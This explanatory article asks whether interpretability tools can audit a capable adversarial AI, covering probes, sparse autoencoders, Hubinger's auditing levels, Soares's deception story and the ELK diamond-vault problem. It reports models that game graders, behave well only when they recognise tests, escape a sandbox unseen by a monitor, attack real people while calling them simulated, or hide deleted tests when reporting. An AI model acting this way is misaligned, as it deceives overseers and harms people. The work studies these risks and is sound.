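# Can interpretability tools audit a capable adversarial AI model? The argument and its link to eliciting latent knowledge

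## What it means to audit a model from the inside

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers hope to use it for auditing, which means investigating whether a model has hidden or unintended aims or behaviours. Auditors can question the model and watch what it does, and they can also read and change its internal state. Internal access looks most valuable when a model would mislead people who judge it by its words and actions. Since about 2019, researchers have argued over whether interpretability tools could ever be good enough to audit such a model, and over what it would take to build them.

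### Weights, activations and layers

A language model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network, a very long calculation that contains billions of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. When a user types a sentence, the network cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*, often many dozens of them. Each layer computes a correction from the lists it receives and adds that correction on:

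h′ = h + F(h)

Here h stands for the lists that enter the layer, F for the calculation the layer performs with its own weights, and h′ for the lists passed to the next layer. These lists are the *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

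Anyone who holds a model's weights can record every activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain, but the activations are hard to interpret. Each layer's activations form a list of numbers, and the network represents far more concepts than the list has numbers. The concepts therefore overlap, so one number may rise for legal prose, Korean text and tables of dates. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a particular pattern across the whole list. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering, the tools that come up most often in this debate, all rely on that assumption to some degree.

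### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. Suppose the property is whether a sentence is in French. The researchers run a thousand French and a thousand English sentences through the network and save each sentence's activation h, a list of numbers, from one layer. They then fit a list of coefficients w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for French and near 0 for English. (σ maps any number to between 0 and 1.) If h had only three numbers, the fitted probe might have w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. The activation (1.5, 0.5, 3) then gives 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the estimated probability that the sentence is in French is 82%.

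A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned something other than the intended property. If all the French examples happened to be recipes, it might be detecting food.

A probe also needs someone to name the property in advance, which a *sparse autoencoder* does not. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with few features active at once. Its training penalises both the error in rebuilding the original activation and the total activity of the features. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers and the dictionary of three features. The feature with direction (1, 0) responds to text about law, the one with direction (0, 1) to text about medicine, and the one with direction (0.6, 0.8) to text about malpractice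 suits. The activation (3, 4) then equals either 3 units of law plus 4 of medicine, or 5 units of malpractice. Both rebuild it perfectly, but the total activity is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours "malpractice". Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it stands for, then label it. Real sparse autoencoders have many thousands of features and never rebuild activations exactly, so the features leave part of each activation undescribed.

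*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. While the network runs, a researcher adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. To get a vector for French, a researcher can subtract the average activation on English sentences from the average on French ones. If adding this vector makes the model start answering an English question in French, the direction affects behaviour, which the probe could not establish. But a large α can push the network into states that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in those states may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

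All of these are *white-box* methods, since they need a model's weights or activations. *Black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs.

### Capable models and adversarial models

Auditing is one of several ways to oversee a model. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research organisation), distinguishes auditing before deployment from monitoring during operation and investigating incidents afterwards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as separate sources of evidence. Auditors have more time because they don't have to decide within seconds whether to block an action, but they have to predict how a model will act in situations that have not yet come up.

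Auditing is harder when a model is capable or adversarial, and hardest when it is both. A *capable* model can do difficult things. The abilities that matter most to an auditor are recognising a test, working out what the investigators are looking for, and planning without writing the plan down. An *adversarial* model would act to make the audit reach the wrong conclusion. Either property can occur without the other. A small model trained to deny knowing a password is adversarial in a narrow way but not very capable. A leading model that answers every question about itself as truthfully as it can is capable but not adversarial.

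Models' ability to plan without writing is growing quickly. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics-competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Auditors have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and the more a model can do without writing, the less auditors can learn from that text. The computation still has to pass through the activations, which is much of the case for examining them.

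A model might hide a fact because training rewarded it for doing so, as with the password, or because it reasons that hiding the fact serves its aims. In the first case, concealment is something like a habit. The model need not have any view about auditors, and the people who trained it know the secret. In the second case, the model might reason, for instance, that its developers would retrain it if it admitted to wanting something they do not want. This kind of concealment can adapt. The model might tell one investigator the truth about a harmless matter and mislead another about a serious one, or change its approach once it learned which tools the auditors use. Trained concealment is much easier to study because researchers can produce it on demand, but they do not yet know how far the lessons apply to reasoned concealment.

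In both cases the model has *latent knowledge*, information it holds and uses internally whether or not its outputs reveal it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such knowledge when people cannot check the answer.

### Why good behaviour in a test may not settle the matter

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. Investigators run 100 independent tests. If the model recognises none of them, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 99.997%. If it recognises 99% of tests, the chance of failure is 0.1% per test and about 10% across all 100. If it recognises every test, the results are identical to those of a model that always behaves well, however many tests the investigators run.

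No current model is known to fit this description, but *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports from pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In one of these tests, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96% figure does not measure how often the model concluded it was being tested, or whether it then acted differently.

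Anthropic's own figure relates more closely to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes it from the company's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how large the effect on behaviour was or in which direction it went.

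An informal experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) gives some indication of both. It used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating, and added one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 matters here because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10% of the time, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming benchmark task with exploitable flaws, it exploited them, and peralice's impression was that outside recognisable traps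 it lies and games graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the results are close to the pattern that worries auditors.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, fits the worry less well. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective moved success rates substantially one way, and telling it an incorrect objective moved them the other way. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. A model that thinks a test is about persistence might, for instance, ignore a warning it would otherwise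 respect. The line in the honeypot experiment also stated what the benchmark measured, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Both suggest that a model's idea of what the examiners want matters more than knowing that it is being tested.

A model can also use the belief that it is being tested as an excuse for bad behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is slipped into software that others depend on, against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an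 attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning treats everything as a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict the same test results, but they predict different behaviour after testing. Evidence from inside the model might show which one is right.

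Monitoring a model's actions during use does not fully make up for the weakness of tests either. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version, which had its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of all runs, so roughly one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

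### A finding, a bound and a clearance

Audits can support claims of different strengths. The weakest, a *finding*, is that the audit found a problem. A tool can produce true findings while missing most of a model's problems. Suppose a sparse autoencoder reveals a feature that responds to chances to cheat, and investigators use it to find a prompt on which the model does cheat. The model's response to that prompt is enough to demonstrate the problem, so nobody has to trust the autoencoder.

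"We would miss at most this share of problems" is a *bound*, and it requires knowing the audit's error rate. Investigators can estimate that rate by practising on models with planted flaws. If an audit missed 5% of such flaws, its chance of catching 60 out of 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, a little under 5%. A perfect score on 60 independent cases therefore supports, with about 95% confidence, a miss rate of no more than 5%. But this bound holds only for flaws like the planted ones. A flaw that arose by accident in training, in a model that reasons about how to hide it, may be much harder to find, and investigators cannot tell from the practice cases how much harder.

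A *clearance*, the claim that a model has no problem, is the hardest claim to support because it covers every input the model might meet and every kind of flaw, including kinds nobody has thought of. A probe tests only for the property it was trained on, a sparse autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained, and steering covers only the directions someone tries. A clean result from all three could mean that the model is sound or that the flaw lies where nobody looked, and an adversarial model would try to produce a clean result.

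Even with a good bound, a model that passes an audit may still be flawed. If one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw and an audit catches 90% of those models without false alarms, about 1.1% of the models that pass are still flawed (0.01 ÷ 0.91). That is a large improvement on 10% and may be enough for many decisions. But the calculation depends on the 90% catch rate, and nobody has a trustworthy estimate of that rate for a capable adversarial model.

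Developers do not claim to have ruled out misalignment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), published before the release of Mythos 5.2, calls unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour "very unlikely". The company bases this judgement on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training its models went through and its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

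## Why a reliable auditing tool seemed to need most of alignment solved, 2019 to 2023

Researchers were already arguing in 2019 about whether any tool could show that a model was safe if the model was trying to pass its audit. Many hoped that looking inside networks would expose *deceptive* models, which behave well in training because they understand the training process and are playing along. A post that year on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, gave a reason to doubt this would work.

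The post divided an audit into two steps. A tool T turns a model m into a description, T(m), that is short enough to read. An overseer O then reads the description and decides whether the model is deceptive. The verdict is O(T(m)), so nothing the tool leaves out can affect it. A readable description of a large model leaves out nearly everything. In the post's example, a model that recognises cars contains a check for dim lighting. The tool omits the check because it looks like an ordinary way of handling dark photographs. But the model's owners will use it at night, and the model treats darkness as the signal to start misbehaving. Even an overseer as intelligent as the model would miss this, because the description doesn't mention the check.

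Suppose the network's decisions form a tree with 10,000 branches and the description has room for 100. A dangerous branch in a random place would have a 1% chance of appearing in the description. If the model understood the tool and could influence its own structure, it would put the branch in a part of the tree that the description always leaves out, and the chance would fall to zero. Researchers call a model shaping its own structure during training gradient hacking, and it is a strong assumption that a model could do this. But to withstand such a model, the tool would need to understand the model's plans about as well as the model does, because otherwise it could not identify the branches that mattered. A tool that good could output "deceptive" or "not deceptive" itself, leaving nothing for the overseer to do.

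The author therefore suggested training a checker directly on the task, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fake images and another learns to spot them. Real photographs are plentiful, but nobody has a collection of models known to be deceptive to use as training data. Nobody can train a human overseer this way either.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had recently worked on the problem at OpenAI, agreed with much of this. He saw little hope of detecting that a finished model was already plotting against its overseers, so he wanted to use the tools earlier. A model gains nothing by deceiving people until it cares about more than its next output. If the tools detect that change during training, developers can intervene, and the tools never have to work against a deceptive model. His *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops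 the same idea, arguing that a safety guarantee need only cover models that training could pass through. The sceptical post was in one respect more hopeful than Hubinger, suggesting that a directly trained checker could catch a finished deceptive model unless that model was much smarter.

### The auditing game

Hubinger still saw finished models as useful for practice. In *Automating Auditing*, Hubinger (2021) adapted a game that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his team had played at OpenAI. In the original, one researcher altered an image classifier, perhaps to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's errors.

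Hubinger's version uses language models and has three human players. The judge writes a specification, for example that the model should complete text as an average person on the internet would. The attacker alters a model to break the specification as badly as possible without the auditor noticing. The auditor then describes what is wrong, and the judge scores the description. The auditor has the weights and can run the model on any input, but can't see the training data or the original model. The attacker and the judge know everything, including what the auditor plans to do.

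In one example, the attacker trains the model on media from one side of politics. The auditor notices only that the model talks about politics too often, and gets a medium-low score. In another, the attacker teaches the model false capital cities, and the auditor finds the errors by inspecting the facts stored in the network. In the most instructive example, the attacker tries to remove all mention of transformers, the type of network behind GPT and Claude, from the training text. The auditor finds that the model does poorly on Wikipedia's machine-learning page, then asks further questions and finds that it has learned about BERT, a particular transformer, but not the word "transformer". The attacker removed less than intended, so the auditor's account of the model is more accurate than the attacker's.

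Hubinger deliberately let the auditor run the model because he wanted evidence that interpretability tools added something to ordinary testing. If attackers could not find flaws that testing would miss, he suggested restricting the auditor, for instance to text from Reddit, and asking the attacker for a flaw that appears only outside that text. He also hoped to automate the auditor by training a language model on pairs of altered models and correct descriptions of the alterations.

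The game is easier than a real audit because the auditor knows there is something to find and the altered model does not change its behaviour in response to the investigation. Hubinger expected a truly deceptive model to fool checks made after training. He valued the game because it requires researchers to consider a whole model, while most interpretability researchers explained whichever parts were easiest.

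### Hubinger's eight levels

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) uses this contrast between parts and wholes to rank what researchers might achieve. It distinguishes *best-case* transparency, which means understanding a chosen part of a model, from *worst-case* transparency, which means finding out whether something exists anywhere in it. One component that helps the model deceive is enough to show a problem, but clearing the model requires showing that no component does. In a model with a million components, researchers who understood 99% of them would still have 10,000 unexplained. Even checking every component may not be enough, because deception could arise from the way several harmless components interact.

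| Level | What researchers could do | What Hubinger expected from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model | Faster alignment research, but no guarantee against deception |
| 2 | Understand how those parts arose in training | Knowledge of which data or training choices produced them |
| 3 | Train on a tool's readings of a part without making the readings false | Control over particular parts |
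| 4 | Establish whether a non-deceptive model has a given property or piece of knowledge anywhere | Reliable detection of flaws other than deception, and potentially a solution to ELK |
| 5 | Explain how such properties arose in a non-deceptive model | A view of good or bad goals as they develop |
| 6 | Train such properties in or out of a model that never becomes deceptive | The point at which alignment comes within reach |
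| 7 | Do what level 5 demands for a model that is trying to evade the tools | Detection of deception, without necessarily a way to remove it |
| 8 | Train deception out of such a model | Any kind of model that developers can specify |

At levels 3, 6 and 8, a tool has to stay accurate when developers train on its readings. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the reading disappears. The model may have stopped caring about coins, or it may still care just as much in a form the tool does not detect. When Hubinger wrote, he considered progress on level 3 "essentially nonexistent".

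Hubinger put deceptive models at the top because he thought they would be harder adversaries for the tool than gradient descent, the adversary at level 6. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps. It will exploit any flaw in the tool that lets it reach a better score, but it works locally and researchers can study each step. A deceptive model might be as intelligent as its auditors or more so. Even without knowing how its thoughts appear in its activations, it could resolve to think about deception very rarely, or to behave well until something extremely unusual happened. Hubinger compared this to people learning to beat a lie detector by reasoning about how it works. He acknowledged that gradient descent has some advantages over a deceptive model, since it acts on the weights directly and training uses far more computation than running the model.

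Tools at the lower levels work only on non-deceptive models, so they are also hard to rely on if nobody can tell whether the model is deceptive.

### The argument in five premises

Hubinger's ranking, the sceptical post of 2019 and an essay that Nate Soares wrote in 2023 together support the following argument:

1. A misaligned model that is capable enough to understand an audit has reason to hide from it.
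2. A tool that can clear such a model must catch ways of hiding that nobody specified in advance.
3. Deception is not a separate part of the network that a tool could look for.
4. The tool must therefore recover what the model knows and what it aims at.
5. Developers could use a tool that does this to train models to be honest.

If all five hold, anyone who builds the tool has solved most of alignment. Each of them has a serious reply.

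### Stopping deception before it starts

A model can have reason to hide bad behaviour even without a long-term plan. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward but try harder not to get caught. He adds that a model with ambitious long-term aims might look more aligned than its predecessors, because it would have to pass every evaluation to be widely deployed. Training would then reinforce those aims.

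Selection can produce hiding even without reasoning. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a case from 2000 in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, he measured the organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Eventually, organisms evolved that recognised the test environment, stopped replicating there, and started again when he released them.

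Hubinger's reply to the first premise is to keep such models from arising. In what he calls *precursor checking*, developers look for something that has to come before deception, such as planning far ahead, instead of looking for deception itself. This requires that deception can't develop without the precursor, but Hubinger notes that even a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so act much like one with a long horizon. The method also assumes that the tools detect the precursor in time and keep working when developers train on them.

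Prevention is probably easier than detection, but only for people who control the training. An outside auditor such as AISI usually receives a model that is already trained. It may also be partly too late for prevention in today's leading models, which often recognise tests, one of the abilities a deceptive model would need. Planning ahead is another, and developers can hardly prevent it if they want models to complete long projects.

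### What auditors can do that the model cannot

The second premise, about unforeseen ways of hiding, may understate what auditors can do. They can restart a model from the same point many times and change one detail each time, and the model will not remember the earlier questions as a person under interrogation would. They can also edit its activations while it runs. Auditors do not have to guess how the model hides information if they can set up situations in which hiding and honesty lead to different actions.

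Auditors can test whether a model is trying to deceive or just following a learned habit by changing what it has reason to believe about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it still whines when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, a learned habit is the better explanation.

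This is harder with language models than with dogs. Smith and colleagues point out that when investigators change a prompt only to alter the model's incentive to mislead, they can change what it believes or lead it to play a role. An apparent lie may then be a sincere answer to a different situation.

There are also some situations that nobody can create to test a model. Hubinger takes an example from Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well until it sees those primes. It can check them with a single multiplication, but auditors cannot produce that input, however often they rerun the model. With access to the weights, they might find where the network records the result of the check and change it from "false" to "true". They could then trigger the bad behavior without factoring the number,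 but they would first have to find the check among billions of weights.

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, think that detecting deception afterwards, or with repeated runs, may be much easier than detecting it from mechanisms alone, but that the easier methods are probably less relevant to the most critical cases. Access to the weights therefore makes many kinds of hiding harder, but auditors still lack a complete list of the ways a model could hide things.

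### Whether deception is a part of the network

The best-known case for the third premise is *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), by Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes a hypothetical AI that plans experiments for a human-run biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that resembles deception. The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays occur because the operators stop to review the instructions, but the AI cannot pursue this, since thinking about how to avoid review would trigger its inhibitions.

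The AI can still treat the delays as an ordinary obstacle. It finds that they depend on how novel the instructions are and what sort of questions the operators have been asking that day. When its reasoning stalls, it uses a method that has worked before and translates the problem into an abstract graph, with nodes for the operators and weights for how carefully each one checks. It searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to send a dozen small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. This gets around its overseers, but its inhibitions don't block the search, because blocking searches of that kind would also damage its ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

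Soares concludes that deception may need no special mechanism. If deceiving the operators would serve the AI's goals, a system that is good at discovering useful facts may discover this one by combining harmless methods. He thinks developers could avoid this in two ways. They could build an AI whose goals deception would not actually serve, or they could understand its thinking well enough to ensure that it never combines those methods to make this discovery. The argument also weakens the case for prevention, because general skills can grow slowly and become dangerous suddenly, the first time the AI applies them to its overseers.

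The story shows that such a failure is conceivable, not that it is likely, and Soares himself calls it fanciful. Mark Xu of ARC asked why the AI would use graphs when it could do something more mundane. He added that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its own thinking, which goes beyond penalising deceptive thoughts. A later reviewer who admired the essay wanted the argument to rely less on stories.

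Angelou and Smith argue that "the model intends to mislead" describes an agent with beliefs and purposes, while interpretability tools describe calculations. Sometimes the two descriptions match. Researchers have found a direction in the activations of some models that reliably makes them refuse requests, so "the model has decided to refuse" corresponds to something a tool can measure. But deception may have no such match. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, without any part of the program representing the idea of a discovered attack.

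The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also consider matching internal features with beliefs and intentions too fragile, and want to base interpretability on behaviour. This is awkward for an auditor, because an adversarial model can control its behaviour most easily.

The premise is therefore plausible, but nobody has established it. Smith and colleagues treat whether models have a consistent internal mechanism for deception as an empirical question, and they argue that researchers lack the clear examples of strategic deception needed to answer it. They noted in 2025 that models at least had to write out their reasoning to carry out complex deception, which gave monitors something consistent to look for. That is less reassuring now because models are rapidly becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

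### Narrower questions and AI assistants

Under the fourth premise, the tool must recover everything relevant that the model knows and aims at, but an auditor might settle for less. A commenter on Angelou and Smith's post proposed looking for any case where a model says the opposite of what it believes. The commenter reasoned that every strategic deception would involve a knowing lie, so if the tool could catch every knowing lie and found none, nobody would need a theory of the model's aims.

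Smith thought this was a good research direction but doubted both steps. A tool may be able to find a simple internal record of the belief that Paris is in France. It is much less obvious that a network holds a similar record for the beliefs an auditor cares about, such as "this safeguard is adequate" or "I can find no security flaw in this program". A model can also deceive without lying, either by saying whatever the user wants to hear without tracking whether it is true, or by making true statements that mislead. For example, a coding model might report that all the tests passed without mentioning that it had deleted two of them.

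A tool that answers only a narrow question can still be enough for some limited decisions. For example, if auditors worry that a model recognises when it is being tested, a tool that measures and suppresses that recognition could make the tests more informative without revealing the model's ultimate goals. The auditors would then have better evidence about one way the model could fail, but not enough to conclude that it is safe.

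AI assistants could make the broader task easier. People cannot examine billions of weights by hand, and Hubinger expected even level 1 to need substantial automation before researchers could apply it quickly to any model. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. He thinks that once AI can automate those sciences, it will have a reasonable chance of automating that kind of alignment research too, unless scheming models selectively interfere with it.

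AISI researchers are more pessimistic. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI research agents could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if none of them was trying to sabotage the work. They attribute this risk to the many "fuzzy" tasks in alignment research, which are hard to supervise. People may be able to check the labels on a million features by sampling, but it is much harder to check a judgement about whether those labels together provide evidence that a model is safe. AI assistants that help with the labelling may not help with that judgement.

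### From reading a model to training it

The fifth premise, that a reliable tool leads to honest models, is the weakest in the argument. A tool can be accurate until someone optimises against it. A tool that catches 95% of deceptive models is a great help when developers use it once, on a finished model. But suppose every training run produces a deceptive model, and the developer keeps retrying with small changes. On average, a model will pass after about 20 attempts, and that model will be deceptive. Gradient descent can find such a model much faster, because it moves directly towards whatever the tool fails to detect.

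This is one reason to keep an auditing tool out of training. Hubinger mentions that Olah tends to prefer using interpretability as an independent check. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a report from the research organisation FAR AI, rates how far a main AI system could exploit the helper systems that train or verify it. It puts the risk at low to medium for auditing tools and high for learned reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. The report describes these ratings as subjective, but they reflect the same difference in pressure.

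Hubinger's own ranking treats detecting deception and training it away as separate abilities, since a level 7 tool could detect deception and still be useless for removing it through training. The premise is still partly true. He considers a deceptive model a tougher adversary than gradient descent, so researchers whose tools could withstand such a model would probably also know how to train on those tools in easier cases. They could then use precursor checking on the next model, even if they could not repair the current one.

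### Which conclusion follows

The argument's premises support the conclusion that a tool good enough to clear a capable adversarial model would solve much of alignment, subject to the reservation about training. They don't show that researchers must solve alignment before they can have the tool. Hubinger takes nearly the opposite view, that alignment gets solved partly by building the tools. He calls transparency the "least replaceable necessary condition" for success and regards level 1 as the most tractable place to start, with scale as the main obstacle.

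If alignment is very hard, the argument implies that we can't count on an audit to tell us whether we have succeeded. Building an audit that holds up against a capable model trying to pass it involves much of the same difficulty. This applies to declaring a model safe, but a crude tool can still find problems.

### What a perfect detector would leave undone

Even with a detector that never made a mistake, developers would still have to decide what kind of model they wanted, which Hubinger calls the training goal. They would have to choose one even at level 8, where they could get any model they knew how to ask for. Hubinger thinks this choice is the easier part and mentions some candidates that seem quite safe, including a direct translator, which would report what a model knows. But a detector could only show whether a model sincerely wants to obey its developer in everything, and developers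 would need some other way to judge whether it should.

Developers would also need a way to respond if the tool found deception. If every model they trained were deceptive, a perfect detector would leave them with nothing to deploy, while competitors who did not use it carried on. Christiano sees this as a limit of detection work in general, though he considers the work important because it can motivate other measures and provide a basis for regulation. "If we do detect misalignment," he writes, "we may not have great responses available." Developers could put more effort into shaping what models learn and controlling what they can do, but extra effort on either may eventually stop helping. They could also slow down, but Christiano expects that to gain months or years, probably not decades, and thinks a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve even with dramatic evidence of danger.

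## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, posed in December 2021

The auditor of an adversarial model has to find out what the model knows while the model resists. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC and Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy studied how to find out what a model knows when it does not resist. The model in their main example has no aims of its own and nothing to hide, yet they found no training method that would reliably get it to report what it knows.

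### The vault

The ELK report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (moving parts that can stop a thief). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate all the actuators, so the AI operates them.

The AI relies on a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate some of these forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A *planner* then searches through many action sequences for the one whose forecast gets the best rating. Nobody has to understand the actions, many of which are too complicated for a person to follow.

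People rate plans by the video, and a plan that replaces the diamond with a replica also produces a good video. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera lens. He succeeds without outwitting the AI, because training rewarded the AI for good ratings and the photo earns one. The AI therefore does better by helping him than by stopping him. The planner might also find such a trick without a thief. ARC later warned in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the real goal, developers may inadvertently build very powerful systems that find creative ways to tamper.

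The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but warn that it may stop working once a sophisticated enough AI carries out complex plans. They also dislike the idea of continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes using what the predictor already knows. To forecast that the video will still show a diamond after the thief has left with it, the predictor has to take the photo into account. The paper therefore adds a *reporter*, a second output on the same network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter shares the predictor's computation of what is going on. If it answers "no" when the owner asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how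 the theft would work.

### Two reporters with the same score

Nobody can train the reporter directly on the hardest cases, because people would often label them wrongly. The obvious approach is to use easy cases and hope that honesty carries over to hard ones. A weak AI operates the vault, and its attempts at tampering are always obvious to people watching. They answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns from their answers. Its training loss is

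L(r) = average over training cases of ℓ(x, q, r(q, z))

Here x is one case, made up of the video so far, the actions, and the video that followed. People feel able to answer the question q confidently, and z is the predictor's internal state after processing the case. The reporter r gives the answer r(q, z). A human labeller judges that answer, and the penalty ℓ is zero if the answer is good and positive if it is bad.

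Two different reporters can minimise this loss. The *direct translator* answers with what the predictor's state z implies about the question q, written T(q, z). The *human simulator* takes only the video and actions, v(z), from that state and answers with what a person would believe after seeing them, written H(q, v(z)).

Let t be the true answer. The cases are easy, so the labellers are right and H = t. The predictor understands easy cases too, so T = t. Both reporters give the answer t every time, every penalty is zero, and the two losses are equal:

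L(direct translator) = L(human simulator) = 0

Both reporters already have zero loss, the lowest possible, so training cannot improve either one. Another million examples of the same kind would not change this. Their answers differ only where a person watching the video would be wrong, as in the last row of this table.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator | Human label |
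|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it and clumsily fakes the picture | A diamond, in an obvious fake | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | The diamond | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

Direct translation may also be difficult. Christiano and colleagues analyse a case where the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator then has to search those points for a diamond and convert the result into the human's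 terms. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, described learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

To show that the distinction does not depend on vague words like "diamond", the ELK report also writes both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts with a few familiar objects, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally. When someone asks whether that object is in a certain place, the direct translator looks for the matching pattern of cells. The human simulator calculates the counts people would see, then works out which objects they would infer from them.

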